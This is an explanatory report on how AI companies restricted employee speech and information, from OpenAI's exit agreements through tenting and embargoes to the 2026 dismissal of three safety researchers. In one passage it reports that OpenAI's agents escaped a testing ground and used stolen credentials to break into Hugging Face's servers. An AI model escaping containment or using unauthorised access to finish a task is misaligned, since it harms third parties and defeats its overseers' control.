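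OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses except where the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Employees who could negotiate such a promise were probably fairly senior, so the exception may have covered some of those who knew most. OpenAI also did not announce any change to the duty to keep its information confidential.

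### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Some of the thirteen signed anonymously because they feared repercussions, according to *Ex-OpenAI staff call for “right to warn” about AI risks without retaliation*.

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, and would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording covers excluding people from share sales as well as cancelling their vested equity.

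The second principle called for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline and had recently formed a safety committee, but The Decoder notes that Altman sat on the committee. An employee with a complaint about Altman might reasonably want another route.

Under the third, companies would let staff raise concerns with the public, the board and regulators, though this did not mean publishing everything. William Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, distinguished trade secrets, which a rival could use to copy a system, from the much larger body of non-public information about a company, which includes internal discussions and safety work that gives no competitive advantage. By his definitions, the fact that managers skipped a test would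 usually be confidential but not a trade secret.

The fourth principle was the most contentious. As AI for Less Suffering summarises it, companies would not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. This is difficult to apply because researchers and managers may disagree about whether a process has failed, for example when the company has reviewed a researcher's warning and rejected it.

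Some critics thought the letter lacked detail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in an accompanying newspaper article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might explain the lack of detail. That is possible, because confidentiality duties remained after the ban on criticism ended, but people with nothing damaging to disclose would also have given few details. The letter is better evidence that insiders felt constrained than that OpenAI was hiding a particular danger.

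*The Open Letter*, published by CASMI, a machine-intelligence safety centre at Northwestern University, objected that the signatories were worrying about a piece of paper when they should have been warning people about AI. But outsiders cannot judge most warnings without facts that only insiders have, so the exit agreement determined which warnings they could hear.

### The SEC complaint and OpenAI's policy

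In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the company had required staff to waive government payments for whistleblowing and to seek its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding people who want to report possible violations of securities law.

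The release that Vox published partly supports the complaint. The departing employee had to give up any money from a claim that a government agency pursued on her behalf, and she needed written permission from the chief operating officer to disclose the company's information. But another section preserved her right to give information to any state or federal agency. She would have had a week to find a lawyer, and a careful one might have told her that she could talk to the SEC, though probably not that she could collect a reward.

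Later that year OpenAI published the first version of its Raising Concerns Policy. The current version meets the letter's demands for anonymous reporting and access to regulators, but its ban on disclosures to the press has no general exception for an employee who has tried every internal channel. OpenAI has therefore not accepted the letter's fourth principle. The dispute over its dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 concerned disclosures outside the company, which its retreat in May 2024 had not addressed.

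### Whether a race or a crisis justified the clause

The threat to equity does not seem to have been a response to an emergency. According to Kwon, it dated from 2019, three years before ChatGPT set off the commercial race and four years before the board crisis. When the threat became public, OpenAI's leaders apologised and did not argue that competition had made it necessary. A spokesperson said that the language did not reflect the company's values.

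The ban on criticism did little to protect secrets, which a separate clause of the release already covered. It might help a company protect its reputation while recruiting against competitors, but any employer could make that argument. Kokotajlo's criticism was about the race itself. He told the press that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build human-level AI, according to Platformer.

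The promise not to sue is easier to defend. Employers often want to settle all possible claims when someone leaves, and many pay severance in exchange. OpenAI added a lifelong ban on criticism to this fairly ordinary release, and what it offered in return for both was equity that people had already earned.

OpenAI seems to have dropped the clause mainly because of publicity. The clause had no expiry date, and no court struck it down. Altman said that OpenAI had already been revising its exit papers for about a month, which may be true, but the timing suggests that publicity mattered more. On 18 May he was asking worried former employees to contact him, and five days later the company was writing to all of them. Sayidali and colleagues also attribute the retreat to media coverage and say that the law had offered little protection. Kokotajlo had expected only a small news story. He was surprised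 when OpenAI's own employees took his side, and he thinks that they made the company change its policies.

### Equity after 2024

OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. In the share sale of December 2024, current employees were to have priority over former ones if staff offered more shares than the buyer wanted, according to Fortune (2024). Each participant could sell up to $10 million in shares. This priority disadvantages all former staff, whether or not they have criticised the company, and OpenAI may only have wanted to reward people for staying. Former employees reportedly also took part in the much larger sale of October 2025. That sale had more than 600 participants, including current staff, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026).

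Google DeepMind's contracts and some of Anthropic's earlier severance agreements also banned criticism, but without threatening equity. People who leave OpenAI may still have to wait for money they have already earned. Fortune (2026) quotes a former researcher named Ho, who had just started his own company and was "stressing about what's going to happen" to his vested OpenAI equity, which made up a huge proportion of his net worth. Someone in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even if nobody has asked him to sign anything.

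## Compartments, publication limits and leak investigations in the race

OpenAI's exit agreements restricted former employees, but between 2024 and 2026, fear of rivals and spies led OpenAI and other AI companies to restrict current staff too. Some could no longer discuss a project with the colleague at the next desk, and others had to wait months to publish a finished paper. Most of the evidence comes from current and former staff who spoke to journalists anonymously, so the details are less certain than the overall trend.

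### Two dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Information first reported the dismissals, citing one unnamed person, and could not establish what either man had leaked. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman five months earlier. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Much less is known about his case than about Aschenbrenner's, which Aschenbrenner described at length in an interview with Patel that June.

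By Aschenbrenner's account, the trouble began in 2023 when he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithms. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly said it was helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, who apparently pressed management about security. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy with him, and human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board. He says the human resources representative also told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist.

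It isn't clear which incident Aschenbrenner meant. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024, reprinted from the New York Times) reports that early in 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging and copied details of its technology from a staff discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff that April, but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers and seemed to be a private individual. This account came from two unnamed people, and the article places Aschenbrenner's memo after the breach. But according to CryptoSlate, OpenAI said it had dealt with the breach and informed the board before he joined. A correction in the transcript of Patel's interview says only that an item once linked there was not the incident he had in mind. He may well have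 meant a later one.

The alleged leak was a separate document. Aschenbrenner had spent a day writing down ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI (AI that can do anything a human mind can). He sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he says was "totally normal" at OpenAI then. He had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and a link to some internal slides did not work for outsiders. When he and others pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. In 2023, OpenAI had publicly set a four-year timeline for its superalignment project, which also leads to 2027. A rival might have learned from the line that OpenAI's internal planning matched its public announcement, but it is hard to see how that would help anyone copy a model.

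By his account, the investigation covered much more than the document. A lawyer asked him about his views on AGI, whether the government should be involved in building it, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the board crisis. Investigators then spoke to colleagues and found the document when they went through his files and messages. They also objected that he had not remembered who received it, and that he had discussed policy with outsiders. If he has the order right, OpenAI questioned his loyalty before it found the leak. But it may have been looking for the source of some other leak, which he might not have known. Silicon UK also mentions an internal investigation before the two dismissals, without giving its subject.

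OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Aschenbrenner disputes her account of the dismissal. He says OpenAI told him at the time that the document alone would have earned him a warning, but that he already had one for the memo. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since a manager could treat the memo and the document as two breaches of procedure and sincerely deny punishing anyone for an opinion. But the first breach would then be telling the directors, who are supposed to supervise management, that the company's security was poor. Patel made this point in the interview, though he also acknowledged that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command.

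Other explanations for Aschenbrenner's dismissal are less flattering to him. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, quotes a current OpenAI researcher who was alarmed by his readiness to anger superiors. Two people told Goldman they had overheard him at a party telling the head of another AI company how many processors OpenAI had. Representatives of both men deny it, and the alleged remark played no part in his dismissal. Aschenbrenner concedes that he was probably annoying about security, and says OpenAI could reasonably have parted with him simply because they disagreed.

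He is an unusual symbol of openness, since he wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets more closely. A company worried about theft needs some control over what staff send outside, because an employee who redacts a document alone may miss something. Questions about loyalty could also be part of a search for a spy. A researcher's opinion on the role of government is harder to connect with theft, as is the warning for writing to the board. Whatever OpenAI intended, safety staff who had been asking outsiders for comments now had reason to stop. The company's leak investigation of September 2026 again concerned safety staff and outside researchers.

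### OpenAI's project tents

OpenAI began tightening its internal security in the summer of 2024 and went much further after January 2025. The Financial Times described the changes in July 2025, citing several unnamed people close to the company. The main change was "information tenting", a form of compartmentalisation in which only people cleared for a project may see its code and data or join discussions about it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

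The best-known tent covered o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, which OpenAI developed under the codename Strawberry. McKay writes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only employees cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared office space. According to The Decoder, people working on the model could talk about it only with colleagues who also had access. An engineer with a question about o1 therefore had to find out who was inside the tent and check who was sitting nearby before asking. The terms "clearance" and "reading people in" come from classified government work, and the practice resembles the wartime compartmentalisation of atomic research.

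Staff found the early version of OpenAI's access controls hard to use. "You either had everything or nothing," one told the Financial Times. Teams had trouble working together and development slowed. Over time, OpenAI gave more people access to only the parts of a project they needed.

The release of a competing model by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in January 2025 sped up the tightening. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had built the model partly by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A person close to OpenAI's security team, quoted by OODA Loop, said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". OpenAI introduced fingerprint checks for sensitive areas and vetted its staff more closely. It kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection and blocked internal systems from connecting to the internet without approval.

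OpenAI disputed that account of its motives. It said it was not responding to any particular incident, and a spokesperson described the changes as investment in "our security and privacy programs", according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. The dates fit both versions, because the tightening began about half a year before DeepSeek's release and then accelerated.

But tents would have done little to stop what OpenAI accused DeepSeek of. Any customer can distil a model from outside by sending it many questions and collecting the answers. The defence is to detect and block suspicious customers, and OpenAI did add safeguards of this kind. Fingerprint scanners and limits on talk in the canteen protect against other thieves, such as an employee who copies code or a visitor who listens. DeepSeek's success may have convinced OpenAI that such thieves would come. That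 is a sensible inference, but a weaker justification than saying that the restrictions responded to a theft.

The 2023 breach is better evidence for tents than the DeepSeek episode. The hacker took staff conversations about technology, and he would have found less if fewer people had been discussing each project in a common forum. Even with tents, most of OpenAI's code stayed in the shared repository that Reuters later described.

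As with any compartment, people outside a tent can't object to what they never see, and most of the people inside are busy building the project. Tents also make leaks easier to trace. If an internal test result appears in a newspaper and 40 people had access to it, investigators can question them all within a week, which they could hardly do with a thousand. That deters employees who want to report a danger about as much as those who sell secrets. However, the effect on critics is an inference from how tents operate, since the people who spoke to the Financial Times complained mainly about slow and awkward work.

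### Google DeepMind's papers and people

DeepMind built its reputation on published research, and many of its scientists joined partly for that reason. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made publication harder, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release. Two people told the newspaper that authors also often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

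One current researcher could not imagine DeepMind publishing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and most leading language models, including those of Google's competitors, are built on it. The example is a good commercial argument for the embargo, since Google published a method that OpenAI then used to overtake it. It also shows what everyone else loses under an embargo, because the whole field, Google included, advanced by building on that paper.

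The embargo covers techniques, and a company can defend it as protection against imitation. That defense is harder to apply to some of the other papers that DeepMind held back. Researchers said that the company had withheld work in which Google's own models performed worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A Google model's bad score doesn't help a rival build anything, but customers and regulators can use the information, and publishing it would embarrass Google. DeepMind might have had a respectable reason to delay a paper on OpenAI's weaknesses if it described a flaw that attackers could exploit before OpenAI had time to fix it. Perhaps DeepMind also wanted to avoid an exchange of hostile papers.

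DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. This reply addressed whether DeepMind still published, but the scientists had complained about which results it published and how late.

The company also slowed the movement of staff to competitors. Business Insider reported the same month that some DeepMind staff in Britain had signed non-compete agreements, which barred them from working for a competitor for up to 12 months after they finished at Google. The report, quoted on Slashdot, relies on four former employees who asked for anonymity because they were not allowed to share the details. DeepMind put some of these staff on garden leave, paying them while they did no work. Al-Sibai reports in *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around* that the period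 was usually six months and more rarely a year. The longer period applied to some senior researchers, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*.

Business Today's *Amid AI race, Google paying DeepMind staff to do nothing* (2025) reports that Google said its terms were in line with the market and that it used them selectively. Full pay softens the arrangement, but the researchers complained mostly about the delay before they could start a new job. One former employee asked who would hire someone who could start only in a year, and called that "forever in AI". Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, had made the complaint public a few weeks earlier.

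A non-compete protects knowledge that never reaches a paper. Suppose a researcher finishes a strategic paper on 1 January and resigns the same day with a 12-month restriction. DeepMind can release the paper on 1 July, when competitors can start using it, but the researcher can't join a competitor until the following January. In those last six months, the restriction protects only what the paper leaves out, such as failed experiments and plans for the next model. That knowledge can save a rival months of work, so the company has good reason to delay its transfer.

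A non-compete does not stop a former employee from criticising Google, though a separate clause in some DeepMind contracts did. But someone on garden leave normally remains an employee and has to follow the company's rules for staff. A researcher who resigned over a safety concern might therefore have to wait up to a year before speaking as an outsider. She would also have to wait longer before another laboratory could employ her, which makes it harder to resign in protest.

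### Dismissals at Meta and travel limits at DeepSeek

Meta confirmed that it dismissed roughly 20 employees in February 2025 for sharing confidential information outside the company, and said it expected to dismiss more. A spokesperson told Quartz that Meta's policies forbid leaking internal information "no matter the intent". Meta did not say what the employees had leaked or to whom. *Facebook parent fires 20 for leaking information* (Roush, 2025) quotes a report by The Verge that Meta had stepped up its efforts to find leakers.

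According to heise online's *Due to leaks to the media*, the dismissals followed leaks about both unannounced products and internal meetings, including one at which Mark Zuckerberg criticised leaking. A competitor could use a product plan but would gain very little from a recording of the chief executive complaining, though employees and the public might learn something about how he runs the company. Meta's rule covers both kinds of leak, and without knowing which ones led to the dismissals, nobody outside can judge how many of the 20 had harmed the business in a way a rival could exploit. Meta did not mention spies or an AI race in its statement. It was also sharing the designs of its AI models freely at the time, so the dismissals probably had little to do with protecting those designs.

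In March 2025 The Information reported, according to Firstpost, that several DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad and that the company's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of some staff, including people in research and development. NDTV cites a journalist at The Verge whose three unnamed sources said the aim was to prevent the disclosure of confidential information. The Decoder noted that it was unconfirmed whether DeepSeek's management or the Chinese government had ordered the restrictions, and unknown how many of the company's roughly 130 employees they affected.

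DeepSeek had openly released R1, the model that alarmed OpenAI, so foreign competitors could obtain it without spying. The travel restrictions must have been meant to protect what engineers knew about how they had made it and what they were doing next. Chinese officials reportedly worried that experts might reveal sensitive information abroad, or that American companies might acquire valuable technology. Keeping engineers in the country is an effective defence against theft, but an extremely broad one. It prevents an engineer from selling secrets in California, but also from attending a conference or a family wedding abroad. It also prevents her from taking a complaint about her employer to a country where she might speak more safely, though none of these reports describes an employee who tried to.

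The travel limits later spread to other private Chinese companies, which asked leading engineers and researchers to surrender their passports, saying their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Employers sometimes presented this as company policy and sometimes as official guidance. In 2026, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that people doing advanced AI work at DeepSeek and Alibaba, including founders and executives, needed approval from the authorities before going abroad. Information Age, which relays the report, notes that the sources did not say how widely the requirement applied.

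The same release contributed to fingerprint scanners in San Francisco and confiscated passports in China. Each side could cite the other's interest in its secrets as a reason to tighten security further.

### After the race changed

Competition can justify secrecy whether a company is behind or ahead. DeepMind tightened its publication rules while investors worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI. By late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 had outperformed its rivals and OpenAI had declared a "code red", according to Fortune (2026). If the embargo was meant to help Google catch up, that would have been a natural time to lift it, but a leader also has discoveries to protect. By August 2026, Google had fallen behind again and missed two dates for its next large model. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, discussed the embargo again that month and gave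 no sign that DeepMind had ended it.

By then Google may have been losing some of the knowledge the rules were meant to keep, because of the rules themselves. Nolan's article draws on figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information. In the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Of those who left in the 12 months before the analysis, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

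That is suggestive but weak evidence. Current and former staff also blamed rivals' cash offers, the prospect of valuable shares at Anthropic and OpenAI, and low morale. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research laboratory "suddenly" had to build products for Google. The publication rules were part of that change, so their effect is hard to separate from the rest. Still, a departing scientist takes far more unpublished knowledge than a paper contains, and an embargo that caused even a few to leave could do Google more harm than good.

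OpenAI's decision to let more people into its tents is the clearest reported loosening of any of these measures. The company was still adding other controls at the time, so the most likely explanation is that the first version had made work too difficult. It isn't clear that any of the companies, including OpenAI, has withdrawn a measure because the threat behind it had passed, and the threat of theft certainly remains.

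OpenAI set end points for the restrictions it placed on its own work in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Work related to its Astra model and to hacking abilities was to stay on hold until it met a tougher security standard. OpenAI could also set end points for restrictions on speech, for example by reviewing a project's tent when the model is released. It has a stronger incentive to do so for training, because its managers can measure the progress lost each day of a pause but may never learn that someone outside a tent would have objected.

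## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety staff in 2026

In the week of 28 September 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The three deny it and believe OpenAI punished them for pressing it on safety and for working closely with outsiders. OpenAI had given up its lifelong ban on criticism two years earlier, and by 2026 its staff could criticize the company bluntly in public. It was much less clear what they could share with outside researchers, or how.

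### What staff could say before the dismissals

All three had publicly voiced alarm while working at OpenAI, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of their posts in his newsletter, thezvi. Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that asked the US government to pace AI development. Korbak, Wang and Balesni reported 394 signatories from OpenAI in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter they published after their dismissal. Wang counted 1,386 in all. If the two counts date from about the same time, more than a quarter of the signatories worked at OpenAI. Signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is safer than objecting alone, and Altman himself later endorsed the idea of pacing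 AI development.

Staff had less say over what the company did. In March 2026 Altman told them that they do not "get to weigh in" on military operations. That month Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware work, resigned over the possible use of AI for surveillance without judicial oversight and for killing without human authorisation. She wrote that such matters were "too important for deals or announcements to be rushed", according to PC Gamer (2026). Altman's remark denied staff a say in how an army uses a model, but it did not forbid them to talk about it. Under the exit papers that OpenAI used until 2024, Kalinowski might have risked her vested equity by explaining why she left.

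Two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, months before one of those tests went badly wrong. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Members of Congress repeated this New York Times account in a letter to Altman (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

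### An investigation without settled rules

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a testing ground. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI agreed to let METR, a safety non-profit, investigate, and METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, also a safety non-profit. The outside team initially had two days on site and eventually had six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

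OpenAI had little precedent for showing outsiders the records of such an incident, and the three researchers write that its policies "were being developed in real time". Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. He worried that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep METR from seeing the company's intellectual property. Both concerns were reasonable, and Korbak's job put him in the middle of the conflict.

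OpenAI also knew that officials were watching how it treated its staff. On 3 August 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Altman about the attack. They demanded that no employee face "any adverse action" for protected whistleblowing or reporting harmful activities, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

### From the Astra article to the dismissals

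A Wall Street Journal reconstruction, carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, is the fullest account of what followed. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) supplies several of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | The Information publishes an article about the design of Astra, OpenAI's newest model. |
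| 12 September | Altman promises outside evaluators "employee-like access". |
| Later in September | OpenAI tells staff that it is investigating the leak. Its security team questions several people and asks Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. |
| About a week after the phone searches | OpenAI summons the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismisses them. |
| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal reports the dismissals. OpenAI says that three people broke its policies on sensitive information. |
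| 8 October | The three publish their letter to OpenAI's safety committees. |
| 9 October | OpenAI's research leaders defend the decision in a public statement. |
| Second half of October | The Wall Street Journal describes the phone searches and the Signal chats. |

OpenAI had good reason to look for the source, because the design of its models was among its most closely guarded secrets. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found some of the three had set those chats to delete automatically.

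Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him. The three researchers also deny it, and say the article damaged their own work. They wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor, an aim that OpenAI's research leaders said they shared. This is a decent argument that none of them leaked on purpose, but one of them could still have made a careless remark to someone who passed it on.

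That possibility is hard to check because the messages were deleted. OpenAI may no longer be able to prove that the chats contained a secret, and the researchers can't prove that they were only scheduling and gossip. OpenAI only asked the three to unlock their phones, but an employee who refuses such a request during a leak investigation will probably look guilty.

### The stated reasons and the replies

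Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says he got no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had objected to "unsanctioned channels". He had written to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal. He calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

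An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not approved Signal but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard, unless OpenAI objected to his using Signal and to what he sent over it, but not to his working with METR itself.

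Balesni says OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. In a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denies sharing any. In August he and others had written a proposal for the agreement between companies. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, removed company secrets, and showed it to Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised the two to speak. Written authorisation would rebut much of the charge, although permission to discuss one proposal would not cover anything else the two men might have discussed.

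OpenAI made a different complaint against Wang, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her this access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal, but nobody did. In a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, she writes that her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by mistake in September, told the executive within minutes, and did not share what she had read.

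Wang's case is the most puzzling of the three, because the OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI must have objected to something Wang did with the access or to something else, and it has not explained which. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI promised to stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. An email opened by accident and reported at once sounds like that kind of mistake, so either Wang has left something out or OpenAI was less forgiving than it claims.

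OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and its research leaders wrote of a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". The researchers had heard rumours about a memo meant for the board. They write that OpenAI never raised the memo with them and that they believe the rumours are based on a mistake.

### Retaliation or enforcement

The argument that the dismissals were retaliation starts with who the three were. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Balesni was pushing for an agreement that would have restricted how OpenAI designs its models, and Wang had coined the term "pacing". All three had annoyed people with power, or had at least been in a position to. OpenAI dismissed them together, for reasons that differed from person to person, and the three say it put none of those reasons in writing.

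However, someone had leaked a valuable secret, and two of the researchers had used an unapproved app to talk to the man whom investigators suspected. OpenAI also seems to have left hundreds of other critics alone. In a group that large, some people will lose their jobs for ordinary reasons. If OpenAI dismissed just 1% of its staff for misconduct each year (an invented figure), about four of the 394 signatories would be dismissed in a typical year without any retaliation. Chance would less easily explain why three prominent safety researchers left at the same hour.

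OpenAI wrote that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, but this denial is weak evidence that it did not retaliate. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it. OpenAI's refusal to give details is likewise only weak evidence that it did retaliate. Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of OpenAI, accepts that a company can have legal, ethical and practical reasons to keep quiet about a justified dismissal.

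The two explanations can also both be true. A manager tired of an employee's objections may treat something as a breach of trust when she would only have warned a more agreeable colleague for it. The best evidence on this would be how OpenAI treated the other people it questioned. If some of them had also used Signal with METR's team and kept their jobs, the company would have to explain what made Korbak's messages worse. If OpenAI dismissed or warned everyone who did so, in proportion to what they had shared, the case for retaliation would be much weaker.

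The policies in force in August, with their dates, would show whether OpenAI had told staff which apps to use with METR. Balesni's authorisation would show what he was allowed to discuss. The mailbox's access logs could show how often Wang opened it, and her requests to the IT department could show whether she had tried to give up her access. Emails about dismissing any of the three that predate the phone searches would be damaging to OpenAI. The company holds most of this evidence, and a committee of its board could ask for it.

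OpenAI had faced a similar accusation over the safety executive it dismissed in January 2026. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT produce sexual content for adults. But an investigator can examine the discrimination charge against her without deciding whether her objections were sound or how she had expressed them.

Korbak and Balesni's breach is harder to separate from their safety work, because that work consisted largely of talking to outsiders and OpenAI objected to how they did it. A penalty for the breach will look to colleagues like a penalty for the work, whatever the managers intended. The executive's case may still have influenced how people saw the later one. Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that the company "has been here many times" and that it offers vague explanations, expecting people to forget.

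### When the rules change during the work

The researchers say they followed the norms of the time, and OpenAI says its policies were clear. Both claims could be true. A company can have a clear general rule against sending internal information over unapproved apps but no rule for an investigation by outsiders. It can also have a rule that everyone ignores during an emergency.

Suppose that one of METR's investigators messaged an OpenAI researcher in August to ask what an entry in the agents' logs meant. A quick answer on Signal would have helped METR finish its report, and a manager who saw it might have been grateful. By late September, after the article about Astra, the company had become much more worried about secrets, and a security officer who read the same answer would have seen an employee discussing internal systems on an unapproved app with a suspected leaker.

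The three write that if "conduct that was considered normal last month" is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI must guess what is allowed. Leopold Aschenbrenner made much the same complaint about his dismissal in 2024. The usual protection is notice. A company can write down the new rule, give it a starting date, name someone who can grant exceptions in writing, and judge earlier conduct by the norms of the time.

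Giving staff notice of rules is harder in an emergency, when nobody knows what the next month will require. OpenAI could also reply that researchers know the design of an unreleased model is secret without being given a special rule. That is true, and it would justify dismissing someone who had disclosed the design. It is a much weaker justification for dismissing someone over his choice of app, or for talking too often to outsiders the company had asked him to talk to.

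### Fear among those who stayed

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote in a post that anyone who did either "could be next, without being told why". These accounts are the most direct evidence of a chilling effect, but they come second-hand from people with a stake in the dispute. OpenAI replied that its staff argue about safety every day, often in highly critical terms.

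Mowshowitz noticed that current OpenAI employees, who are normally talkative online, had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, or thought it unwise to discuss colleagues whose cases they didn't know. Nobody seems to have surveyed them. OpenAI could count how many staff contacted outside researchers or used its internal reporting line before and after October, but it has not published such figures.

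The dismissals will probably make some staff afraid to work with outsiders, even if OpenAI was entirely in the right, because three people who did so closely could not say afterwards which rule they had broken. OpenAI could reduce this fear by setting out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, as the letter requested. Mowshowitz called clear and good rules on this "a key early test".

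### Questions from Congress

On 29 October Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 19 colleagues wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

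Casar and his colleagues called the three "apparent whistleblowers" who had lost their jobs for sharing information with an outside group. In this sympathetic description, they conceded a point that the researchers dispute. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and that their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. Because their defence is that they had permission, even a strong statute, such as California's whistleblower law for AI developers, may be a poor fit for their case. They would have a better claim to be called whistleblowers for the concerns they raised inside OpenAI.

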